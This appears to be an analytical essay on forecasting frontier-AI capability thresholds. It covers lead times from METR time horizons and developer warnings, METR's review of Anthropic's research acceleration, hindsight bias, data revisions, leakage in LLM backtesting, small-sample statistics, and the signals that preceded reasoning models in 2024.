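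The comparison favours METR's method, because the simulated models succeeded and failed according to the same kind of curve that the method fits. Real models follow such a curve less closely. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, failed a few easy tasks. Still, the simulation shows that a developer can cause its own detection lag by cutting the most expensive tasks and keeping the same pass mark.

### Three public warnings from developers

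Some developers have said that they expected to cross one of their own thresholds. In February 2025, Anthropic said that its next model might need stronger biological safeguards, and it activated them in May. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models would soon reach High biological capability, a level in its safety framework that requires extra safeguards, and applied the label in July. For hacking, OpenAI wrote in its system card of 18 November 2025 that it expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future", gave a similar warning in December, and applied the label in early 2026.

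| Warning | Declaration | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on biology, February 2025 | May 2025 | 2–4 months |
| OpenAI on biology, June 2025 | July 2025 | Under 2 months |
| OpenAI on hacking, 18 November 2025 | Early 2026 | About 1½–4½ months |

Outsiders could use most of this time, because the warnings were public from the start. If they took three weeks to decide on a response, they would still have had more than a month left in Anthropic's case, but may have had almost no time left after OpenAI's biology warning.

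The target event in all three cases is a company's own declaration. A company may apply safeguards because it can no longer rule out a capability, even if it hasn't shown that the capability exists. OpenAI's system card describes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as "being treated as" High in biology, and doesn't state that the model reached that level. Anthropic's biological threshold, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons of mass destruction. The novice trial found no such help from mid-2025 models. Lead times measured to the real capability could therefore be much longer than those in the table, and the capability may not exist yet.

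Companies also know more than outsiders about their unreleased models, and they decide when to release a model and when to apply a label. Their warnings are therefore partly announcements of their own plans. The warnings help anyone who has to prepare, but three successful ones don't show how often a developer would give notice of a danger it hadn't planned for.

The warnings were specific about the type of capability and the safeguards it would trigger, but less specific about how strong the capability was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises Anthropic for defining most of its thresholds without numbers. Numerical thresholds are difficult to set. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to derive common thresholds from the expected harm at each level of capability. It proposes a minimum threshold for hacking but reports important quantitative uncertainties,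 and it finds even less data for biology.

### What the tests showed before Mythos Preview

OpenAI's November 2025 system card, published about five months before Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the most capable hacking model OpenAI had deployed. Based on its hacking tests, OpenAI judged the model to be below the High threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

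OpenAI concluded from past attacks that caused severe harm that an attacker needs to find advanced exploits, carry out an attack from start to finish, and do so consistently. It used three tests it associated with these skills and acknowledged their limits. Capture-the-flag challenges are hacking puzzles with a planned solution, so they don't show whether a model can run a realistic campaign. CVE-Bench covers only flaws in web applications. Cyber Range has the model break into a simulated network, which has no active defenders and less clutter than a real one. OpenAI therefore considered excellent results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

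This was a good warning about the type of skill. Automating the discovery and exploitation of important flaws is close to what Mythos Preview did when it found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. OpenAI was also right to expect a model to cross the threshold soon.

The warning was much less specific about scale. None of the three tests had models search operating systems or browsers for unknown flaws, so their scores could not have shown how many a model would find. OpenAI introduced Cyber Range in April 2025, replaced some of the capture-the-flag challenges in July, and expanded Cyber Range from two scenarios to five in August. These changes kept the tests useful but made it harder to fit a trend to the scores. A browser maker that read the system card in November had reason to prepare for better automated hacking, but no particular reason to expect a model to find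 thousands of flaws by April.

Karnofsky had outlined a more direct test 16 months before the release. Developers would give security researchers early access to a model and see whether they found and exploited software flaws much faster. Karnofsky also described the main danger, that the number of serious flaws might overwhelm the people who repair them. Running this test on each successive model might have revealed a rising trend. If developers had tested only Mythos Preview, they would have found a capability that already existed, although defenders could still have used the time before a wider release.

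### Close access to Anthropic, and several readings

Evidence about hacking becomes more specific as the event approaches, because testers can eventually watch a model break into something. It is harder to observe how much AI is speeding up research, even from inside the company developing it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold for this in Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026. Anthropic crosses the threshold if overall capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the work rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

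This threshold is more precise than most. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a similar one and calls it simple and transparent. But analysts can't test a finished model for it. They have to measure a rate of progress over many months, compare it with an earlier rate, and estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

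In its public risk report of August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

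METR also conducted its own investigation at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on training, computing power, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

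METR published its findings on 5 November. It compared growth in AECI scores since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offered two possible reasons why the figure was lower with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It was much less confident in its estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

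People who accepted these findings still disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The company had just said in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the investigation, concluded from the published report that Anthropic already had. A sceptic could point out that the main estimate is slightly below two, that AI accounts for only part of it, and that METR's baseline may differ from the one in the policy. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to agree on thresholds when they design a test, so that they don't have to debate them when the results arrive. Anthropic had set a number in advance, but people could still disagree about how to measure it.

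Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers vary even more. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagreed.

Cotra worked in the other direction, from the pace of progress. Capability depends on computing power as well as methods, so for better methods alone to double the overall pace, they have to improve about two to three times as fast. Experiments also need computing power. If it matters about as much as researchers' labour, effective labour has to increase by roughly the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra settled on about a tenfold increase because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic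 staff informally reported a figure of about 12. All these figures could be consistent, because Kwa's result is a lower bound, but they don't show whether researchers are twice or ten times as productive.

METR's access did help with some questions. Mowshowitz argues that a single jump when Mythos arrived could explain the scores from public models alone, but that scores from unreleased models rule this out. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

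Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. The evidence came late and from inside the company. It was specific about where the acceleration was happening and what kind of work it affected, but much less specific about how large the acceleration was, how much AI had contributed, or when it had passed a factor of two.

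The warning also reached outsiders late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public learned of this possible crossing 16 weeks after 15 July. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier pace, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would previously have made in about 32.

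## Reconstructing what was knowable at the time

Anyone who now looks up how far Anthropic's models had got by July 2026 will find evidence that outsiders didn't have until November, and may credit them with a warning they never received. To estimate an indicator's lead time from past episodes, an analyst has to keep later knowledge out at every stage. One procedure for doing so is:

1. Choose the target event and fix its date, using a criterion that someone could have written down beforehand.
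2. Choose the indicator and the alarm rule, including the threshold and how long an alarm may stay open before it counts as false. Write them down before looking at the indicator's history.
3. For each past date, collect only the material that people could have had on that date, in the version they would have seen.
4. Apply the rule to each date in order and record the first alarm.
5. Do the same for quiet periods, which are periods of the same length that the event did not follow.
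6. Report all the lead times, together with the misses and the false alarms.

### Why the right signal looks obvious afterwards

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's view of what led up to it. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and assigned a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One passage described Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. Some students read only the passage. Fischhoff divided the others into four groups and told each group that a different outcome had occurred.

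Students who had read only the passage gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, which allowed 24 comparisons of this kind. In all 24, students given an outcome rated it more likely than students who had read only the passage, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Students' beliefs about the outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant to them. According to the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this the most relevant of the passage's 12 facts, at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Similarly, an analyst who knows how good Mythos Preview was at finding software flaws will notice the hacking scores in an old system card and overlook the biology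 scores.

Trying to ignore the outcome helped very little. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, and knowing the outcome still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. In a third, students who knew an outcome had to guess the answers of other students who didn't, and the increase was 8.7 points. Fischhoff suggests that people may reason backwards from the outcome, which is like solving a maze from the exit and never seeing the wrong turnings.

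The effect may be less dependable than these figures imply. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the work, two of which failed. The third, with 890 participants, found an effect of 0.6 standard deviations in a repeat of the second experiment.

The experiments grew partly out of Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, which Fischhoff credits in a later essay, *Hindsight bias*. The book showed how hindsight led people to blame the naval commander, Husband Kimmel, for missing signals that had been buried in noise. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," Wohlstetter wrote, but beforehand she found it obscure and open to several conflicting meanings.

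The best protection against hindsight is a mechanical alarm rule that someone who had never heard of the event could apply, such as "the first listed model with a 50% horizon above three hours." A rule based on "signs that models were getting better at hacking" leaves room for hindsight because the analyst has to decide what counts as a sign and already knows which ones turned out to matter.

### Figures that have changed since

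A data vintage is the version of a dataset that was available on a given past date. Economists have studied the problem for decades because governments keep revising their statistics. Orphanides (1997), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, looked at the Taylor rule, a formula that recommends an interest rate:

$$R = 1 + 1.5\,\pi + 0.5\,y.$$

Here *π* is inflation over the past year and *y* is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy is producing more or less than it can sustain. The formula had become popular partly because it closely matched the interest rates that America's Federal Reserve had set since 1987.

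That match depended on revised data. Orphanides recalculated the recommendations for 1987–1992 from the estimates Federal Reserve staff had made at the time, and some differed from the revised-data recommendations by almost two percentage points. Most of the difference in the average recommendation came from the output gap, which averaged −1.25% in the original estimates and −0.23% in the data available in 1994.

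The revisions also led to a mistaken account of Federal Reserve policy in 1992. With revised data, the Federal Reserve seemed to have kept rates below the rule that year, and some observers explained this as help for an economy with financial troubles. With the data it had at the time, its rate was above the rule throughout the year. The committee that dates American recessions also didn't announce until December 1992 that the recession had ended in March 1991, 21 months earlier.

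Orphanides used a notation that works for any indicator. Let *x*<sub>*t*|*s*</sub> be the value for date *t* as it stood on date *s*. If the alarm threshold is *c*, the alarm goes off on

$$t_{\text{alarm}}=\min\{\,s:\ x_{t\mid s}\ge c\ \text{ for some } t\le s\,\}.$$

An analyst who downloads today's file is calculating something else, the first *t* for which *x*<sub>*t*|today</sub> is at least *c*.

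### How METR's revisions move an alarm

METR has changed its time-horizon figures twice in ways that matter here. In January 2026 it switched to the larger collection of tasks and to different software for running the tests. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in how it fitted the success curves. The fitting program had penalized steep curves, which made all the curves too shallow. For a strong model, which succeeds on most of the tasks, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake had exaggerated its horizon.

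| Model | Date listed | Earlier figure | Later figure | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | New tasks and software |
| GPT-5 | 6 August 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | New tasks and software |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | New tasks and software |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | About 14 h 30 min | 11 h 59 min | Corrected curve |

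People now quote a figure of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but METR first published a different one. Aigazine reported the original figure, with an interval from six to nearly 98 hours.

These changes move the date of an alarm by months.

| Alarm threshold | Alarm date on the figures available at the time | Alarm date on the later figures in the table above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 6 August 2025 (GPT-5) | 16 April 2025 (o3) |
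| 3 hours | 19 December 2025 (Opus 4.5) | 6 August 2025 (GPT-5) |
| 12 hours | 20 February 2026 (Opus 4.6) | After 20 March 2026, and by 8 May at the latest |

Using the figures available at the time, an alarm set at three hours came two to three months before METR tested Mythos Preview. The later figures seem to put it seven to eight months before, which overstates the notice people had by four and a half months. At 12 hours, the later figures instead omit an alarm that people did receive. The threshold was crossed in February, but the corrected figure 11 days later was one minute short of it. The March correction may also have shifted the dates for the two lower thresholds, since o3 was only a minute over two hours. METR says it lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20% and for earlier ones by less.

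The January revision also changed the growth rate. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while those for most newer models rose, so the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. A two-hour alarm would now be expected to give about 13 months' notice of a 16-hour model, three doublings later, instead of about 16. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, but it considers the new collection better overall. Most of the new estimates lie inside the old confidence intervals, but the revisions were still large enough to change which model set off the alarm.

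The revised series also covers fewer models. METR initially re-estimated only 14 of the 33 it had measured before, leaving out some that were far from the frontier or no longer available. An analyst using only the new series at that point would not have found Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR first published its time-horizon method in March 2025, so there is no earlier vintage of the data to use. METR's estimate of GPT-4's horizon is a few minutes, but nobody could have based an alarm on that figure when the model came out in 2023. An indicator's history should start when people could first have consulted it, even if researchers have since filled in earlier values.

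METR keeps its original series online next to the current one, with a dated log of additions and corrections, so an outsider can reconstruct most vintages of the data. Many organisations overwrite old figures instead. If the original figures are lost, the analyst can look for them in contemporary news reports or archived copies. If they can't be found there, the analyst should give a range of alarm dates that allows for revisions of the usual size.

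### Who could have known

The same development can have different alarm dates for insiders, outsiders who put clues together, and readers of published results. METR and Anthropic had test results for Mythos Preview in March 2026. In April, an outsider could infer from the restricted release that the model was unusually strong at hacking. Readers of METR's public list had to wait until May, so a lead time measured from March is about two months too long for them.

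The published date is usually the easiest to establish. For insiders, the analyst needs dated documents, because people often misremember what they expected. In a study Fischhoff describes, students estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the outcomes they believed had happened. AI developers interviewed about what they saw coming are likely to make the same mistake.

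The inferences an attentive outsider could have made are the hardest to judge, because doing so requires reconstructing the view of someone who didn't know the outcome. Students in Fischhoff's third experiment failed to do this. A reasonable standard is to count an inference only if somebody wrote it down at the time or if it follows from a calculation specified in advance. Cotra's forecast of January 2026 meets this standard because it has a date, a number and a stated basis in the trend available at the time.

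One correct forecast doesn't show that an outcome was knowable at the time. When hundreds of people make predictions, an analyst who searches afterwards will nearly always find someone who was right. A fair assessment compares that forecast with everything similar forecasters predicted on the same date. In the spring 2026 survey of AI experts, for example, the typical answer was much too low, so a few accurate answers wouldn't show that the public had received a warning.

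### Episodes chosen because something happened

Most studies of warnings start from a memorable event and look for signs before it. This makes almost any indicator look good. Suppose an indicator goes off at random in 30% of quarters. It has a 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76%, chance of going off at least once in the four quarters before an event. Someone who studied only the events would conclude that it catches about three-quarters of them up to a year ahead. Checking the quiet periods would show that it also goes off in 76% of years when nothing follows.

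A subtler problem is that whether an event occurred affects which histories an analyst sees. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) tested two statistics that ecologists use to warn that a population or a lake is approaching a tipping point. These were rising variance and rising autocorrelation, meaning that each measurement increasingly resembles the one before. They simulated 1,000 animal populations whose conditions never deteriorated, and 266 still collapsed by chance.

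Boettiger and Hastings then examined the period just before each collapse. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to be rising then than in the simulations as a whole, although there was no slow decline to detect. A population can only collapse by chance if it moves quickly away from its normal size, and that movement raises both statistics. It would be wrong to count these rises as successful warnings, because most populations showing them would have recovered.

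A fitted model of an approaching tipping point did better and found no decline in any of the 266 cases, though Boettiger and Hastings caution that this method may also be subject to the bias. They see replicated experiments as the real solution. Howe's training runs are an example in AI, but the industry's past three years cannot be rerun.

The same bias could affect an analyst who studies only the models that surprised people most. Record-setting models tend to have had some luck in the tests, so the months before a record may show a temporary acceleration. Choosing episodes by a rule, such as every model that set a new record on a particular index, can help if forgotten records are included.

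Successful warnings can be missing from the record. In *Warning Intelligence*, an account of how American intelligence tries to foresee attacks, Grabo observes that the public remembers failures such as Pearl Harbor, while a success may go unnoticed even inside the government because "a non-event attracts no attention". A list of famous surprises therefore omits both false alarms and the most successful warnings.

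### Asking a language model what it would have predicted

A language model that finished training before an event can't have been trained on the outcome, so using one seems to avoid hindsight bias. An analyst could give it documents from August 2025 and ask how likely a model like Mythos Preview was to appear by the following April. Researchers already backtest AI forecasters this way.

It is hard to keep later knowledge out when using a language model to reconstruct what was knowable at an earlier date. Most of the capable models were trained on data from after that date, so some researchers have told them to ignore anything later. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions settled before their training ended than on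 later ones. The instruction closed 48% of that gap.

Part of that gap could be because the later questions were harder. Li and colleagues checked this by comparing DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek's training cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions from after both cutoffs. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

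Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. Li and colleagues found no reference to later events in nearly 99% of the reasoning they checked from reasoning models, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others. The instruction worked worst on politics, where it closed only a third of the gap, perhaps because heavy news coverage, which famous AI releases also get, fixes the outcomes more firmly in a model.

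Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, explain why even a little leakage matters. They assume that leaked knowledge pulls a forecast part of the way towards the true outcome:

$$P=(1-w)\,P_{\text{honest}}+w\,Y,$$

where *Y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and *w* is the strength of the pull. The Brier score is then (1 − *w*)<sup>2</sup> times its honest value. Suppose a model would honestly have given an event a 10% chance, and the event happened. With *w* at one half, the forecast becomes 55% and the Brier score falls from 0.81 to about 0.20, a cut of three-quarters. If the alarm rule was a forecast above 50%, half-remembered news would have set off an alarm that the model's legitimate knowledge could not.

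When the forecast without leakage was already 90%, the same pull improves the Brier score by less than 0.01. Leakage therefore distorts scores most for surprising outcomes, which are the ones people most want to study for missed warnings.

Zhang and Stadie show that comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, the usual check for leakage, doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, so the answers couldn't have been in the training data. Four of the five still did better on earlier questions, which is the pattern people take for leakage. A model's training data is more informative about the months close to its cutoff, and this gives it a legitimate advantage on earlier questions. Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone can't separate this advantage from leakage, however many questions the analyst adds.

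Their remedy is to bring in outside information. One option is to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Another is to compare the model with a similar one that had no access to the answers. Using these methods, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that had looked suspicious on the usual check. The methods can still miss small effects, but the result shows that some backtests may be usable.

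Other leaks come from the question or the documents. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021, asked again in 2025, about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows the answer is already settled can deduce that it is no. Similarly, asking a model in which month an AI first found thousands of software flaws reveals that an AI has found them.

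Search engines also leak later information, even when results are restricted by date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, pages about the city's virology institute ranked prominently, though the pandemic that made it famous began a year later. They recommend using a fixed archive of dated documents and a simple search method that wasn't trained on later data. They also warn that stated training cutoffs are unreliable and that only a model's release date puts a firm limit on how recent its information can be, provided nobody has since updated its instructions.

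The safest arrangement is therefore to have a model released before the event read an archive that also ends before it. The model's forecasts are still weak evidence about what people could have known, because an older model may miss a warning that a good human analyst would have spotted. Newer models may be more useful for sorting thousands of old documents by a fixed rule, with a person checking the date and wording of any document that triggers an alarm.

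### What a handful of episodes can establish

Even a flawless reconstruction usually yields very few cases. Suppose an analyst finds no false alarms in eight quiet periods. If the true false-alarm rate is *f* and the periods are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *f*)<sup>8</sup>. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$f_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/8}\approx 0.31.$$

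An indicator with no false alarms in eight quiet periods could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 31%, the upper bound at 95% confidence. At that rate, an alarm from an indicator that catches 90% of events raises the probability of an event from 10% to only about 24%. Getting the bound below 5% would take 59 quiet periods without a false alarm. A single false alarm in the eight periods would raise the bound to 47%.

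Successive periods from one history are seldom independent. If the eight periods carried only as much information as four independent ones, the bound for a clean record would be 53%.

Small samples are better at showing that an indicator has some value than at showing how much. Suppose an indicator gave an alarm before all three events in a study and in none of the eight quiet periods. If its alarms were unrelated to events, the chance that all three would fall in the right periods out of 11 is 1 in 165. But that figure applies only if the indicator was chosen in advance. An analyst who tried 100 unrelated indicators, each with three alarms, would have about a 46% chance of finding at least one with a perfect record.

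Lead times from three episodes are similarly uncertain. Each observed lead has an even chance of being above or below the true median, so the chance that all three fall on the same side is 2 × (½)<sup>3</sup>, or 25%. The range from the shortest to the longest therefore contains the median only 75% of the time. With *n* independent leads the figure is

$$1-2^{\,1-n},$$

which first exceeds 95% with six.

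Someone planning a response has more reason to worry about an unusually short lead than about the median. The public warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI about their own thresholds gave only three leads, two of them from the same company. If the next episode is like those three, each of the four is equally likely to have the shortest lead, so there is a 25% chance that the next will give less notice than any before it. With 19 past episodes, the chance would be 5%. A government therefore shouldn't treat the shortest lead so far as a guaranteed minimum.

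## What the indicators showed before reasoning models arrived in 2024

Reasoning models are a good case for a dated reconstruction because many of the papers and news reports that came before them still carry their original dates. The episode has two target events, and people could have predicted either without the other. The first is the public arrival of a new method with OpenAI's release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The second is the faster growth in capability that followed.

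### When the release and the acceleration happened

o1-preview was an early version of o1, which OpenAI was still finishing. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an exam for America's strongest high-school mathematicians, with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, released four months earlier, solved 12%. OpenAI had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and its accuracy kept rising with more of this training and also with more time to think.

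It is harder to establish that progress then sped up. The most careful test, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), covers four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, and two that Epoch AI built itself. One of those two is built from several mathematics benchmarks, and the other from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

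Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. One option used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. Epoch AI then backtested the curves, adding one result at a time, and compared them mainly by their typical error up to six months ahead.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

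The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so AI progress may not have sped up as much in other work. WeirdML V2 had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. Several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so the growth rate is uncertain. Developers also made several changes within a few months, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, and the study can't separate their effects. Using the winning pair of lines requires knowing which models are reasoning models, so nobody could have forecast with it before the first one existed.

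The date of the acceleration depends on the method. Epoch AI earlier fitted a line with a single bend to its index, and its best estimate for the date of the bend was 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Taken literally, this puts the acceleration before o1-preview. But the two parts of a bent line have to meet, so this method can't represent a sudden jump. Epoch AI's September 2026 update has separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The line for other models rises by 6 points a year. The line for reasoning models starts almost 5 points above it in September 2024 and rises by 14 points a year. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, so a jump in September could look like a bend many months earlier.

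A clearer way to date the acceleration, which someone could have specified beforehand, is to find the first model that scored above the 90% prediction interval of the older trend. o1-preview scored 135.8, about six months ahead of that trend but still inside the interval. The full o1, released on 17 December 2024, scored 142.7, above the upper limit of 139. This rule therefore dates the acceleration to 14 weeks after o1-preview. Epoch AI calculated the interval with later data, so an analyst in 2024 would have drawn it somewhat differently.

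### The idea in published research

The idea of letting a model think longer had been public for years. Inference compute is the computing power a finished model uses to produce its answers. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far it could replace training compute in Hex, a game in which players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, a method in which a model learns a game by playing itself, and varied how many continuations the models examined before each move. A model trained with a tenth of the compute could play equally well if it searched about 15 times as much. Jones had expected much less extra search to be enough, and credits Kaplan, now at Anthropic, with suggesting the measurement. The experiment used no language models, so its results do not show whether the same trade-off holds for them.

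In March 2022, Zelikman and colleagues published *STaR*, a method for training a language model on its own reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning on a large set of problems. When it gets one wrong, researchers give it the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. They then train the model on the reasoning that ended in correct answers and repeat the cycle. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the gains were comparable to those from training a model 30 times larger.

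This approach broadly resembles how OpenAI later trained o1. Zelikman and colleagues considered it very general and thought others could build more sophisticated techniques on it. They also found that GPT-2 was too weak to start the cycle even in arithmetic, and that yes-or-no questions produced a lot of bad reasoning because a model can often guess the right answer.

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* compared ways of training a model to grade mathematical solutions and found that feedback on each step worked much better than feedback on the final answer alone. OpenAI reported that using the step-trained grader to pick the best of many generated solutions solved 78% of a sample of problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. A year later, GPT-4o solved 60% of MATH problems with one attempt each. Generating many solutions and picking the best had therefore already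 produced a large gain 15 months before o1-preview. In September 2023, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown advertised jobs in multi-step reasoning, mentioned the 78% result and promised more ambitious plans.

Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos, 2023) gave the best general description of the effect. It estimated that a combination of techniques could let developers trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse, across a factor of 100 to 1,000. More capable versions of public models therefore probably existed already, but were too expensive to offer widely. The trade was most favourable for tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. On these tasks, a millionfold increase in inference compute might replace a thousandfold increase in training compute. Villalobos didn't expect many economically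 important tasks to be like this, which was probably an underestimate, since programming became one of the areas where reasoning models improved fastest.

Later evidence supports the rough size of the trade-off between training and inference compute. MIRI, an American institute that studies AI risk, compared models on difficult science questions in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. A model with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens to match the larger one. By April 2024, Epoch AI had worked out that developers should use similar amounts of compute for training and inference if one could replace the other.

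The last research signal appeared only weeks before the release. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested one of Google's PaLM 2 models on MATH. They either trained it to revise its own answers or trained a second model to score each step and guide a search. With extra inference compute, the model could beat one 14 times larger on problems it could sometimes solve unaided, but the extra compute hardly helped on the hardest problems. They also noted that earlier results for several of these methods had been largely negative, so a careful reader of the literature in mid-2024 had reasons for doubt.

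### Q\* and Strawberry in the press

Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), first published on 22 November, described an OpenAI project called Q\*. An unnamed source said that it could solve grade-school mathematics problems when given vast computing resources, and that researchers were very optimistic about its future. Reuters could not verify these claims.

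The same report also made the more dramatic claim that staff had sent the board a letter warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The next day a source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board’s ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023). In *Why OpenAI’s Breakthrough Isn’t a Harbinger for Humanity-Ending AGI*, Palazzolo took the mathematics seriously but played down the danger. Dismissing the whole story because of the letter would have meant missing a good signal.

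Outsiders soon worked out part of the method. In *The Q\* hypothesis*, published on 24 November, Lambert (2023) guessed from public papers that Q\* combined a search through branching lines of reasoning, a model that graded individual steps, and training data written by AI. In December, Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q\* project* offered a reconstruction based on OpenAI's own publications. Even Marketing AI Institute, which teaches marketers about AI, described the underlying idea as giving models more time to respond.

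By July 2024 the project had been renamed Strawberry. Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) reported that Strawberry was a special way of training a model after pretraining, and that a source had likened it to STaR. Someone had therefore publicly linked STaR to OpenAI's next model before reasoning models arrived, so an analyst who picks out the STaR paper today isn't relying only on hindsight.

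Reuters could not find out how close OpenAI's Strawberry was to release, although the company had been telling developers privately that it was about to launch much better reasoning. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) covered the same news sceptically and placed human reasoning "somewhere on the horizon", two months before o1-preview came out.

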